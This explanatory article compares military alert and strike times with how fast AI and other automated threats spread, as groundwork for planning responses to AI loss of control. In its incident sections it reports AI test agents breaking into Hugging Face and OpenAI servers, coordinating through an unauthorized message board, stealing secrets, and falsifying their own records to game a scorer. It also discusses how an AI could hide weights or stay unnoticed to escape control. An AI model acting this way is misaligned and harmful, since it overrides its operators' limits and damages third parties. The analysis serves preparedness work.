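# Military alert, mobilization and strike times compared with automated threats

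## What is being timed and how the comparison works

Military response time is the interval between a hostile act and a countermeasure taking effect. Some nuclear missiles and fighter aircraft can launch within minutes of an order, while a large army needs weeks or months to assemble, equip and move. Armed forces set these times with other states in mind. A newer question is whether any of these forces could act soon enough, within hours, against software that causes harm without a human operator.

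An automated threat is harmful action by software without a person directing each step. The software may be an AI agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps by itself. An armed force could strike AI-controlled infrastructure, meaning data centers, networks, power equipment or machines that an AI system operates against the will of their owners or the state. The extreme case is called loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Many automated threats would be much less severe, but the timing comparison works the same way for them.

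Military planners need this comparison to decide which units to keep on alert and which permissions to seek in advance. A minister's adviser may need it in the middle of a crisis, when asked what can still be done by the next morning. Someone reading a scenario in which bombers stop a runaway system by evening needs it to judge whether that timing is feasible.

Some governments already plan for AI emergencies. China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and a national standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. In the United States, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at the research organization RAND. The participants, some of them current or former senior officials, played the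 cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. They faced a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. One game week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. By then the agents had spread through such systems worldwide and were taking control of factories.

### The six steps

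The response time is a sum:

response time = notice + identify + approve + launch + travel + confirm

| Step | What happens | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone sees the harm and recognizes that it calls for a response | An organization that can act has the report |
| Identify | Investigators establish who or what is behind the attack (attribution) and which physical machines the attacking system runs on (location) | Planners have a culprit and a target |
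| Approve | Whoever holds the authority weighs the options | The order goes out |
| Launch | Crews plan, arm and prepare | The aircraft, missile, unit or command leaves |
| Travel | The force covers the distance | The blow lands |
| Confirm | Analysts check whether the strike had the intended effect (damage assessment) | Commanders know whether they must strike again |

Gruetzemacher divides the sequence differently, into detection, verification, response and recovery. This follows ordinary practice in computer security, but his framework leaves out detection and verification. Those two steps matter a great deal for timing, and "response" is too broad a category, because a bomber and a firewall change differ mainly in how long they take to launch and travel.

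The count starts at the first harmful act, which may come long before the first alarm. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that detection currently relies on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its own developers, with little independent checking. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

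Attribution and location are separate findings, although people often confuse them. Investigators may know that an AI agent is responsible without knowing where it is running, or they may find the building without knowing who started the software. In the RAND exercise, players lacked attribution, and the choice of force depended on it because a government could hardly combine the responses they wanted in each case. If China had launched the attack, players regarded it as an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent had launched it, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks.

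Approval can be slow because nobody has agreed what counts as an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so decision-makers may spend the first hours of the approval step working out whether the incident qualifies.

Even a countermeasure that consists only of software takes time to launch. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a hazard-analysis method from systems engineering to AI, and one of its cases is a system that monitors chat messages for threats. The paper identifies significant delays between a decision to change the monitoring and the change itself, caused by testing and deployment cycles and by approval processes. In the meantime, threats that use new patterns of communication go undetected.

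If a strike works, the harm stops at impact, and the hours spent confirming the result don't change that. But nobody knows at impact whether the strike worked, and a second strike usually has to wait for confirmation. A careful estimate therefore gives both the time to impact and the total time including confirmation. Confirming that a strike has stopped an AI system is harder than assessing physical damage. Gruetzemacher describes a contained system that has hidden copies of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on consumer devices, with a program that restarts it once the authorities relax their measures.

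Many military terms describe parts of this sum. *Quick-reaction alert* keeps armed fighters and their crews ready to take off within minutes, which shortens the launch step. *Launch under attack* means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an enemy launch but before the enemy warheads land, so notice, approval and launch must all fit within the warheads' flight time. In air and missile campaigns, *deliberate targeting* means selecting and approving targets over days, before anyone assigns aircraft or missiles to them. *Dynamic targeting* uses forces already available to strike targets that turn up too late for that process. *Mobilization*, at the slow end, means calling up reserves and assembling, equipping and moving large forces.

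### Which steps can overlap

Adding the six steps end to end gives the time for an organization that does one thing at a time. Real ones do better. Ships can sail toward the area and ground crews can arm aircraft while ministers are still arguing. If forces start to prepare as soon as someone notices the attack, the sum becomes:

time to impact = notice + the longer of (identify + approve) and (prepare + move into range) + final flight

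The force then adds delay only if it is slower than the investigators and politicians. Aircraft already based nearby seldom would be, but an armored division nearly always would.

Other steps have a fixed order. A ballistic missile needs target coordinates before launch, so even a crew on high alert cannot fire without them. An aircraft can take off toward an area and receive the exact target in flight, but it still needs that target before it can release a weapon. Damage assessment can begin only after the weapon hits.

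The RAND players looked for "no-regret" options, measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, so part of the response could start before the attacker was identified. These included hardening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military command systems, and isolating data centers that might be compromised, though that still requires knowing which data centers to isolate. The players also doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of connected machines at all, so starting early may not achieve much.

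Approval can be given before a crisis through pre-delegated authority, which is permission to act under stated conditions without a new order. Gruetzemacher's "circuit-breakers" go further and act automatically, as a stock exchange does when it halts trading in a crash or a reactor does when it shuts itself down. He recommends them for accidental incidents caused by systems interacting too fast, but prefers escalating measures, each with its own authorization, against a system that actively works to undermine human control. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the widest shutdowns, those of power and production, because a false alarm would do catastrophic damage.

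A prepared response falls between full automation and a fresh debate. Chatham House, a London institute, judges that complete improvisation would probably take too long in an AI crisis. It recommends ready-made tools, though states would still have to decide to use them.

### Response time against spread time

Whether a four-day response is fast or slow depends on the threat's spread time, which is how long the threat needs to copy itself, or its effects, beyond the reach of a given countermeasure. Spread time differs between countermeasures, so an estimate that uses one figure for all of them will be misleading. For example, a system that has copied itself from one data center to a second is beyond the reach of a bomb aimed at the first, but may still be within reach of an order that cuts off both.

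A countermeasure helps if at least one of two conditions holds:

1. its response time is shorter than the spread time, or
2. the threat still depends on the target when the blow lands.

The first condition covers a threat that is still in one place. Gruetzemacher describes a short window after a highly capable system has broken free but before it has set up redundant infrastructure. During this window, it still runs on computers and networks that people can identify. He also allows that some kinds of incidents could unfold faster than human decision cycles, in which case the window may close before or during the approval step.

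The second condition covers a threat that has already spread. A hundred copies of an agent may all fetch their instructions from one server, or a fleet of hijacked machines may draw on a single power station. Destroying that server or station still helps on the fourth day. But such dependence is easier to assume than to prove. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that shutting down clusters of computers and network links works only if the system's survival depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, and that somebody has to verify this first when the adversary is sophisticated.

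*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a related inequality called "control lag", in which the interval between consequential changes to deployed AI systems is shorter than the time needed to assess them and put an adequate response in place. The paper deals with testing and institutional reform, which are slower than air strikes, but its caution also applies here. Control lag does not by itself establish that safeguards fail, because existing restrictions may already cover a change. Similarly, a strike may still be useful when the response takes longer than the spread time, but the case for it then rests entirely on dependence.

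### A one-hour flight inside a four-day response

Suppose that at midnight an AI agent begins sending false commands to the switches of a regional power grid. This case and its numbers are invented.

| Step | Hours | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 20 | Engineers take the first outages for faulty equipment |
| Identify | 38 | Investigators rule out a foreign state and trace the commands to one data center abroad |
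| Approve | 26 | Ministers, lawyers and the host government confer |
| Launch | 5 | Crews plan the strike and arm the aircraft |
| Travel | 1 | The aircraft fly to the target |
| Confirm | 6 | Analysts study images and watch whether the commands stop |
| Total | 96 | |

The bombs fall at hour 90, and at hour 96 the government knows whether they worked. The flight takes about one percent of the total time, so an aircraft twice as fast would save half an hour.

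Suppose the agent needs 48 hours to copy itself to data centers in other countries. The strike at hour 90 then comes 42 hours too late. If crews arm the aircraft while ministers confer, the bombs fall at hour 85. If the government had also delegated its authority beforehand, so that approval took no time, and the crews had finished their preparations during the investigation, the bombs would fall at hour 59, still 11 hours after the agent had finished copying itself. In this example, only faster detection or tracing could satisfy the first condition. The second might still hold, because the strike at hour 90 would stop the copies abroad if they cannot run without a database in the original building.

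An estimate of "about an hour" here includes only the flight time and leaves out the rest of the response. This is the most common mistake in such estimates. Flight time is easy to look up and calculate, and it gives a dramatic figure.

Readiness is the time a unit needs after an order to be ready to move. The military definition expressly excludes transit, so a readiness time is not an arrival time. A battalion with a readiness of two days and a sea voyage of nine arrives on the eleventh day after the order, and the order comes only after someone has noticed the attack, identified its source and approved the deployment. If a headline says such a force "can respond in 48 hours", it means that the soldiers will have packed their equipment by then but will still be at their home base.

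### What the estimates rest on

No government has publicly reported a military strike against an AI system that was out of human control, so every estimate of how long one would take relies on indirect evidence. Launch and travel times come from armed forces that trained or fought against human opponents. Published incidents involving AI agents give some idea of how fast automated harm unfolds. Exercises show how officials reason under pressure, but they are a poor source of durations. In the RAND exercise, for example, the week that passed before attribution was written into the script, so it doesn't measure how long a real investigation would take.

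The nearest physical parallels are recent attacks on data centers in ordinary wars. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes these attacks as a new front. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex. The strikes were retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own data centers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Such attacks show that drones can reach these buildings and disrupt the services inside. Planners can learn much less from them about the early steps in the total time, because the targets were large fixed sites with known owners.

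In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud-computing facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Mint's *Decoded*, AWS said in September that it could not restore the data held only at two of the sites, while most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or from copies that were still accessible. An AI system could likewise survive the loss of a facility it depended on if it had a copy elsewhere and could obtain enough computing capacity to run it without the provider's help.

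## How fast automated incidents unfold and how late people notice

Spread time and the time before anyone notices depend on the threat, so the best guide to them is past incidents with reliable dates, not a list of military forces. An estimator needs four dates for each incident: the first harmful act, the first notice by someone able to respond, the attribution and the disclosure. The time from the first harmful act to notice is the notice step of the sum, and the time from notice to attribution is part of the identify step. The disclosure date matters because a government cannot order a strike until it knows about the incident, and a company often learns of such an incident before its government does.

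### Worms that spread in minutes

On January 25, 2003, the worm Slammer, a program that copied itself from machine to machine without human help, spread through database servers around the world. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines. At the initial rate, it would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in under two and a half minutes, but its own traffic clogged the networks and slowed it down.

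NotPetya, which destroyed data on the machines it reached, struck on June 27, 2017. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired magazine, it spread through the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds and through part of a transit hub in 16 seconds. The security company ESET found that, to prepare, the attackers had tampered with updates of a Ukrainian accounting program from April 14, 74 days before the destruction began. The American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, more than seven months after the attack.

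The notice time for NotPetya is therefore ten weeks if measured from the first tampered update, or minutes if measured from the first destroyed machine. Either starting point is defensible, as long as the analyst states which one they used and measures the spread time from the same moment.

Worms give a lower limit on spread time, because an AI system that had to copy itself whole would usually spread more slowly. The Slammer worm fitted into a single network packet of about 400 bytes. If a large model's weights take up one terabyte (an assumed size), copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 2.2 hours, and the copy then needs suitable hardware to run on. This delay doesn't apply when a system spreads only its effects, for instance by taking over other people's machines and directing them from where it already runs.

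### Hugging Face: about a day

The published times for one AI incident are precise to the minute. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill inside OpenAI's research network. They targeted Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

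OpenAI gives the times in UTC. An agent reached the open internet at 00:06 on July 8, about three hours after the start of the earliest test runs that Wijk and colleagues examined. At 04:38 on Saturday, July 11, an agent obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on one of the company's machines. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked machines). The attack took about a day from the first theft of data to that level of control.

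The number of agents in the attack also grew that day. Agents had set up a message board without OpenAI's authorization, and when one of them reported the first success against Hugging Face, others stopped what they were doing and joined. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 20 percent of active agents were taking part before that report and over 90 percent later, or roughly 700 agents in all. This growth, comparable to a military mobilization, took less than 12 hours. Some agents took on coordinating roles and assigned others to parts of the attack.

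At around 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, since the agents had not been discussing any shared deadline. This was very unlikely to be a deliberate defense, because OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face incident until eight days later. The remaining agents were still copying source code at 00:50 on July 13. Hugging Face locked them out later that day, at least 44 hours after the first theft.

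This incident has different spread times for the stolen data and for the models. Data and credentials left Hugging Face within hours, and nothing done to OpenAI's computers afterwards could bring them back. The models ran on those computers, so the attack depended on them throughout, and activity fell sharply once most of the runs ended. Shutting the computers down would have stopped the attack on the third day as well as on the first. The second condition (continued dependence on the target) therefore held for a countermeasure aimed at OpenAI's computers, even though the effects had long since spread.

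The two reports are not fully independent, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the intrusion from the two companies. They also used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read much of the transcript material. Their sequence of events still agrees with OpenAI's on the main points, and errors of an hour or so would not change the comparison with military forces.

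The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated network attack of 32 steps and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. This figure describes human effort and should not be used as a spread time. A machine may work through each step faster, or take hours on a step that a person would find easy, and many agents can try different steps at once. The completion rate in such a test should not be used as a spread time either, because it measures the chance that an attack succeeds rather than how long it takes.

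### Nine days to find the source

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week but does not give the hour. The attack happened on a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

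Investigators then used AI models to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job Hugging Face would normally expect to take days. The commercial models they tried first blocked the work because the safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company switched to an openly available model on its own machines. By July 16, Hugging Face knew how the attack had worked and that AI agents had carried it out, but not which model the agents used or who ran them.

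OpenAI did not know either, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began to find out through a separate alert at 12:03 on July 19, when agents were attacking its internal network. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. On July 20 the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched.

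Attribution took nine days from the first theft, and it happened partly because the agents had also attacked their owner. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, remarks that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. A government might then have had to choose a response before anyone could name the source.

Stopping the models took longer still. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads of the model family involved by July 23. It ended all training and use of the main model on July 25, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family. This last shutdown came ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI owned the machines and did not need another government's consent.

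### Dates and lags in 2026

The table lists the Hugging Face attack and other incidents from 2026. The figures in brackets are days since the first act. "By" marks a latest possible date. A company must have noticed an incident by the day it disclosed it, but the true lag may be shorter. Where only the month is known, the lag is a range.

| Incident | First act | First notice | Attribution | Disclosure |
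|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach outside organizations during tests | April | By July 30 (at most 91–120) | By July 30 (at most 91–120) | July 30 (91–120) |
| Incident in a test of Google's Gemini | May | By September (at most 93–152) | By September (at most 93–152) | Confirmed in September (93–152) |
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face | May 13 | September (111–140) | September (111–140) | September (111–140) |
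| AI access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance program | June 18 | By September 10 (at most 84) | By September 10 (at most 84) | September 10, to the government (84) |
| OpenAI agents take over an internal server | June 26 | Alert June 27 (1); recognized as a compromise July 5 (9) | June 27 (1) | August (36–66) |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13 (2) | July 20 (9) | July 16 by Hugging Face (5); July 21 by OpenAI (10) |

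In the June case, agents gained administrator access to an internal server at 20:15 on June 26, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to be stopped. The agents kept their access until July 5, when responders investigating an outage found it and took the server offline. Someone saw the activity within about a day, but it took nine days for anyone to recognize that it called for a response, so an estimate of the time to first notice should use nine days.

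Reports can also fail to reach the people who would act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that around May 26 an internal team saw agents using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet. Almost six weeks later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or its significance.

Outsiders noticed the May case first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence in September that OpenAI's agents had used two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face from May 13. OpenAI's August report had covered part of that day's activity, but researchers thought the probing went further than the report described. Two people familiar with another case, involving the software repository RubyGems, told the same reporters that OpenAI's staff realized their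 AI was responsible only after an outside group found the activity.

Legal reporting deadlines can shorten the time between noticing an attack and disclosing it, but they don't help if the system's owner hasn't noticed the attack.

Full timelines were published later than any of these dates. Hugging Face published its technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27, and the METR report followed on August 26, 46 days after the first theft. An adviser in the middle of a crisis will have much poorer information than the table contains.

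### Would a destructive attack stay hidden as long?

Three months, based on the long lags in the table, would be too long for the notice step in an estimate of a large destructive attack. The incidents in the table grew out of tests in which the agents were trying to pass an assignment or find a file, and most of what they did left other people's services running. Victims of NotPetya, by contrast, knew within minutes that something was wrong because their screens went dark.

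OpenAI's case supports the same point. The takeover of the internal server continued for more than a week after the first alert. On July 4, the agents generated so much traffic that the server became unavailable, and responders found the compromise while restoring it. If the agents had set out to destroy the server on the first day, the investigation would probably have started that day.

However, people can notice damage at once and still take a long time to recognize an attack, as the engineers did in the hypothetical power-grid case. A crew busy restoring service may have nobody free to ask why it failed. A destructive attack shortens the first part of the notice step, before anyone sees a problem, but does less to speed up attribution. Everyone could see NotPetya's damage, but the governments concerned still took months to publicly name a culprit.

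The sample omits incidents that nobody has found, which would have the longest lags. It also omits most attacks caught and stopped in the first minute, because they rarely lead to a public report. These omissions bias the lags in opposite directions. Half of the rows come from one company, whose agents worked in connected systems over one summer, so they are weaker evidence than separate cases would be. Lags in later incidents could also be shorter because companies had reason to improve their monitoring after July.

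It is therefore reasonable to estimate detection times for open destruction separately from those for theft, spying or the quiet takeover of machines. People might take minutes to hours to see open destruction, and then hours to days to recognize it as an attack. For the other harms, detection within days is an optimistic estimate, and months are plausible.

### A fast threat and a slow one

What matters to a force is the time that remains once someone has noticed:

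time left = spread time − time to notice

A force meets the first condition if identification, approval, launch and travel together take less than the time left. The following cases are invented, but the fast one moves at roughly the pace of the Hugging Face attack. The delay in noticing in the last column is close to the ten weeks of preparation before NotPetya.

| | Fast and visible | Slow, noticed early | Slow, noticed late |
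|---|---|---|---|
| Spread time | 24 hours | 60 days | 60 days |
| Time to notice | 2 hours | 10 days | 75 days |
| Time left | 22 hours | 50 days | None (15 days too late) |
| Forces that could still be in time | Those that can strike within hours, if identification and approval are also quick | Most, including some ground forces | None, unless the threat still depends on the target |

A slow threat is easier to stop than a fast one only if someone notices it early. In the last column, bombers are as late as infantry.

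Whether a hostile AI system would move fast or wait is disputed, and the incidents give only partial evidence. It would have good reasons to move fast, because each day it waits, someone may find it, repair the weakness it relies on or end the run. The agents in the Hugging Face case had limited budgets for their tasks and acted on each discovery as soon as they made it. Wijk and colleagues describe no long pause to stay hidden.

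A system that expected its operators to shut it down on discovery would instead have an incentive to stay unnoticed until it had copies in several places. Gruetzemacher's short window for reaching a newly escaped system would then close before anyone knew of the escape. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. These falsifications were small in scale, and the agents meant them to deceive the test's scoring program, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. This is evidence that agents can hide their actions, but it does not show whether they would hide for months.

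A threat can also go quiet without anyone planning it. On July 13, agents stole a key that let them create administrator credentials on OpenAI's server. Six days later, agents running a different model found material the earlier agents had left behind and regained the same access. Someone watching the server during those six days might have concluded that the danger had passed.

The hardest case for armed forces is a long undetected phase followed by a short destructive one, as with NotPetya. Slow forces can't use the first phase to mobilize, because nobody has seen the threat yet. The destructive phase may then end before even aircraft on alert can reach a target. Ground troops can still be useful afterwards if the system depends on particular sites, since soldiers can hold those sites for weeks.

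Slow forces have another problem if people discover the system while it is still quiet. Calling up reserves and moving heavy equipment takes weeks and is hard to hide, and an AI system with access to news or official communications might learn of it. It would then have a reason to act at once instead of waiting, and planners who had counted on 50 days could face the fast threat in the first column.

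## Forces that act within minutes: nuclear missiles and fighters on alert

In the hypothetical fast attack, officials had 22 hours left once someone noticed it. Nuclear missiles in silos and fighters on quick-reaction alert can launch in a tiny fraction of that time. They are fast because governments also spent decades shortening the other steps, in each case for one particular kind of attack. Sensors watch for that attack, officials rehearse the decision, and crews wait close to the weapons. These launch times are a useful guide for an AI threat only if those other arrangements still apply.

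### A US launch under attack

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) describes the steps the United States would take in response to a Russian missile attack. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer who later became a researcher at Princeton University and campaigned against nuclear weapons. In the table, NORAD is the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and Strategic Command is the headquarters that commands US nuclear forces.

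| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' hot exhaust and alert the warning teams | Notice |
| 4 | Teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Notice |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference | Approve |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | Approve |
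| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight, and the teams confirm the attack | Identify |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Approve |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option, and the Pentagon war room checks the president's identity code | Approve |
| 18–20 | The war room writes and transmits the order | Launch |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order's codes, set the targets and unlock the missiles | Launch |
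| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Launch |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads land | |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire | Launch |
| 50–60 | US warheads land in Russia | Travel |

US missiles can therefore leave their silos 22 minutes after the enemy launch, but the response time is 50 to 60 minutes. The sequence doesn't include damage assessment because the first salvo doesn't depend on it.

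Several steps overlap. The president starts deliberating before the ground radars have confirmed the attack. According to Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), war room staff listen to the conference and start preparing the order before the president has finished choosing. Officers may also cut the briefing to 30 seconds.

The schedule is based on a missile flight time of about 30 minutes from Russian territory. A missile fired from a submarine near the American coast could hit Washington in about 15 minutes, before the president is supposed to announce a decision at minute 17.

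Bombers are much slower. If already armed, those based in the United States would begin releasing their weapons 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. In peacetime they carry no nuclear weapons, and Blair estimates that loading them takes 12 to 24 hours. With about eight hours of flying, an unarmed bomber would need 20 to 32 hours before it could release its weapons.

### Ten minutes to decide, or two

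The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis's timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, leaves 2 to 3 minutes at best. Both estimates start from the same half hour but cover different parts of the decision.

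The larger figure covers the time the president has to absorb the information, review the options and decide. In Blair's sequence, this takes eight minutes, from the start of the briefing at minute 9 to the decision at minute 17. Lewis counts only the time for weighing options after officials have determined that an attack is under way and assessed whether it is a false alarm. In Blair's sequence, ground radars may not finish confirming the attack until minute 15, which would leave a president who waited for them two minutes to decide.

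This reconciliation is rough, because Lewis may divide the half hour differently from Blair, but it shows how much the answer depends on the evidence a president wants before acting. Two minutes is the better figure for a president who wants a second type of sensor to confirm the attack first.

### Whether the president has to hurry

The deadline applies only if the missiles must be launched before the enemy warheads land. Many analysts argue that they don't have to be, because enough US weapons would survive an attack. Submarines at sea are hard to find, and bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of missiles in silos also survived a first strike. According to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, the Biden administration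 confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack.

*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, agrees that survivable forces make a decision less urgent. It still recommends keeping the option to respond quickly, because an attack is harder to plan for an enemy who expects a quick response, and a president can always decline to use that option.

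Blair doubts that a president would feel free to decline. He describes exercises in which officers press for a decision within six minutes, and quotes a former head of the strategic forces who said that the system pushed presidents "invariably" toward launching under attack. He also considers the command system more vulnerable than the submarines. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) adds that if the president dies before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor will be very difficult. The argument from survivable forces is therefore strong for the weapons but weaker for the people and communications needed to order their use.

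Falcone and colleagues support "decide under attack", a compromise proposed by retired admiral James Winnefeld. The president would give the order during the warning but set a later time for carrying it out, and could cancel it if the warning proved false. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt this, because it creates problems for deterrence and reassuring allies.

A country that waits until after a nuclear attack to retaliate loses weapons but can still hit most of its intended targets the next day. If it waits that long to strike an AI system, the system may have already spread beyond the target.

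### What the speed rests on

Five conditions allow the launch sequence to fit into half an hour.

1. **Dedicated sensors.** Satellites and radars watch continuously for missiles, which give off heat and follow paths that computers can project to a point of impact. Warning crews have about three minutes after the first data arrive to give a preliminary assessment.
2. **One decision-maker.** The president needs nobody's consent. Advisers may miss the call altogether, as Blair says they sometimes did in exercises and real incidents, and the process continues without them.
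3. **Prepared options.** The president chooses from war plans that officers have already written and military lawyers have already reviewed. Blair estimates that a prepared option takes minutes to execute, while a new one could take hours to days.
4. **Fixed targets.** The missiles hold the coordinates of their wartime targets in memory. In peacetime they point at the open ocean, and crews can switch them to a stored target almost at once.
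5. **Crews on duty.** Launch crews are at their posts day and night with the codes they need to check an order. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) quotes Blair's estimate that land-based missiles would fire two minutes after receiving the order and submarines after 15.

If the third condition is not met, for example because a president asks for a strike on a building that appears in no existing plan, planning could add hours or days before launch, although the missile would still fly as fast.

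### How long false alarms lasted

Warning systems have several times reported attacks that were not happening. These cases show how long trained crews took to reject a false signal, even with sensors built to detect attacks.

| Date | False signal | Time to resolve | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | Test data showed a mass Soviet attack on NORAD's live displays | Under 6 minutes, or 8 by another account | Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off |
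| May 28, 1980 | A computer fault showed thousands of missiles | 6 seconds | None |
| June 3, 1980 | The same component showed 2, then 200, then 2,020 missiles | 32 minutes to the end of the conference | Bomber crews started engines; a command aircraft in the Pacific took off |
| June 6, 1980 | The fault recurred | 17 minutes to the end of the bomber alert | Bomber crews started engines |
| September 26, 1983 | A Soviet satellite system reported five US missiles | Minutes for a judgment, about 15 for certainty | The duty officer reported a false alarm |
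| January 25, 1995 | Russian radar took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile | Minutes; the rocket fell into the sea after 24 | Disputed |

The shorter time for 1979 is from Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter, which accompanies Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within 60 seconds, officers at two command centers noticed details that did not fit a real attack. The satellites and radars were working normally and detected no launches. The eight minutes in the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* run from when the test data appeared to when NORAD assessed that no attack was under way.

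The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a more dramatic version from Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary. In his account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, received a call at three in the morning warning of 250 Soviet missiles, and then another warning of 2,200. One minute before he intended to telephone the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so the official memorandum is the better source for the times.

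On June 3, 1980, a faulty computer component at NORAD sent false missile data to the bomber force's headquarters. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the sensor data on their boards showed no missiles. The emergency conference still didn't end until 32 minutes after the first false display, which is longer than a missile's flight from Russia. An estimate should therefore allow time for officers to find good reason to doubt an alarm, and more time before they are ready to cancel the response.

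The bomber crews received orders within two minutes to start their engines. Their headquarters took this step even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because starting the engines protected the aircraft and could be reversed. According to a White House fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon, the commander then told the crews to shut down the engines but stay in their aircraft. The players in the RAND exercise were looking for "no-regret" measures of this kind.

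The Soviet alarm of 1983 depended much more on one man. RFE/RL reports that Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command. He instead told his superiors that it was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. But he later told the Sun Journal that he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure. After making his report, he had to wait about 15 minutes to learn whether missiles would land. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes after the satellites, showed nothing unusual.

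It is unclear how far the 1995 alarm went. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) says that Russian forces were on high alert and President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, said in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin that day. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He says standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory before firing. His account fits the quick resolution better, although Yeltsin claimed to have used the briefcase.

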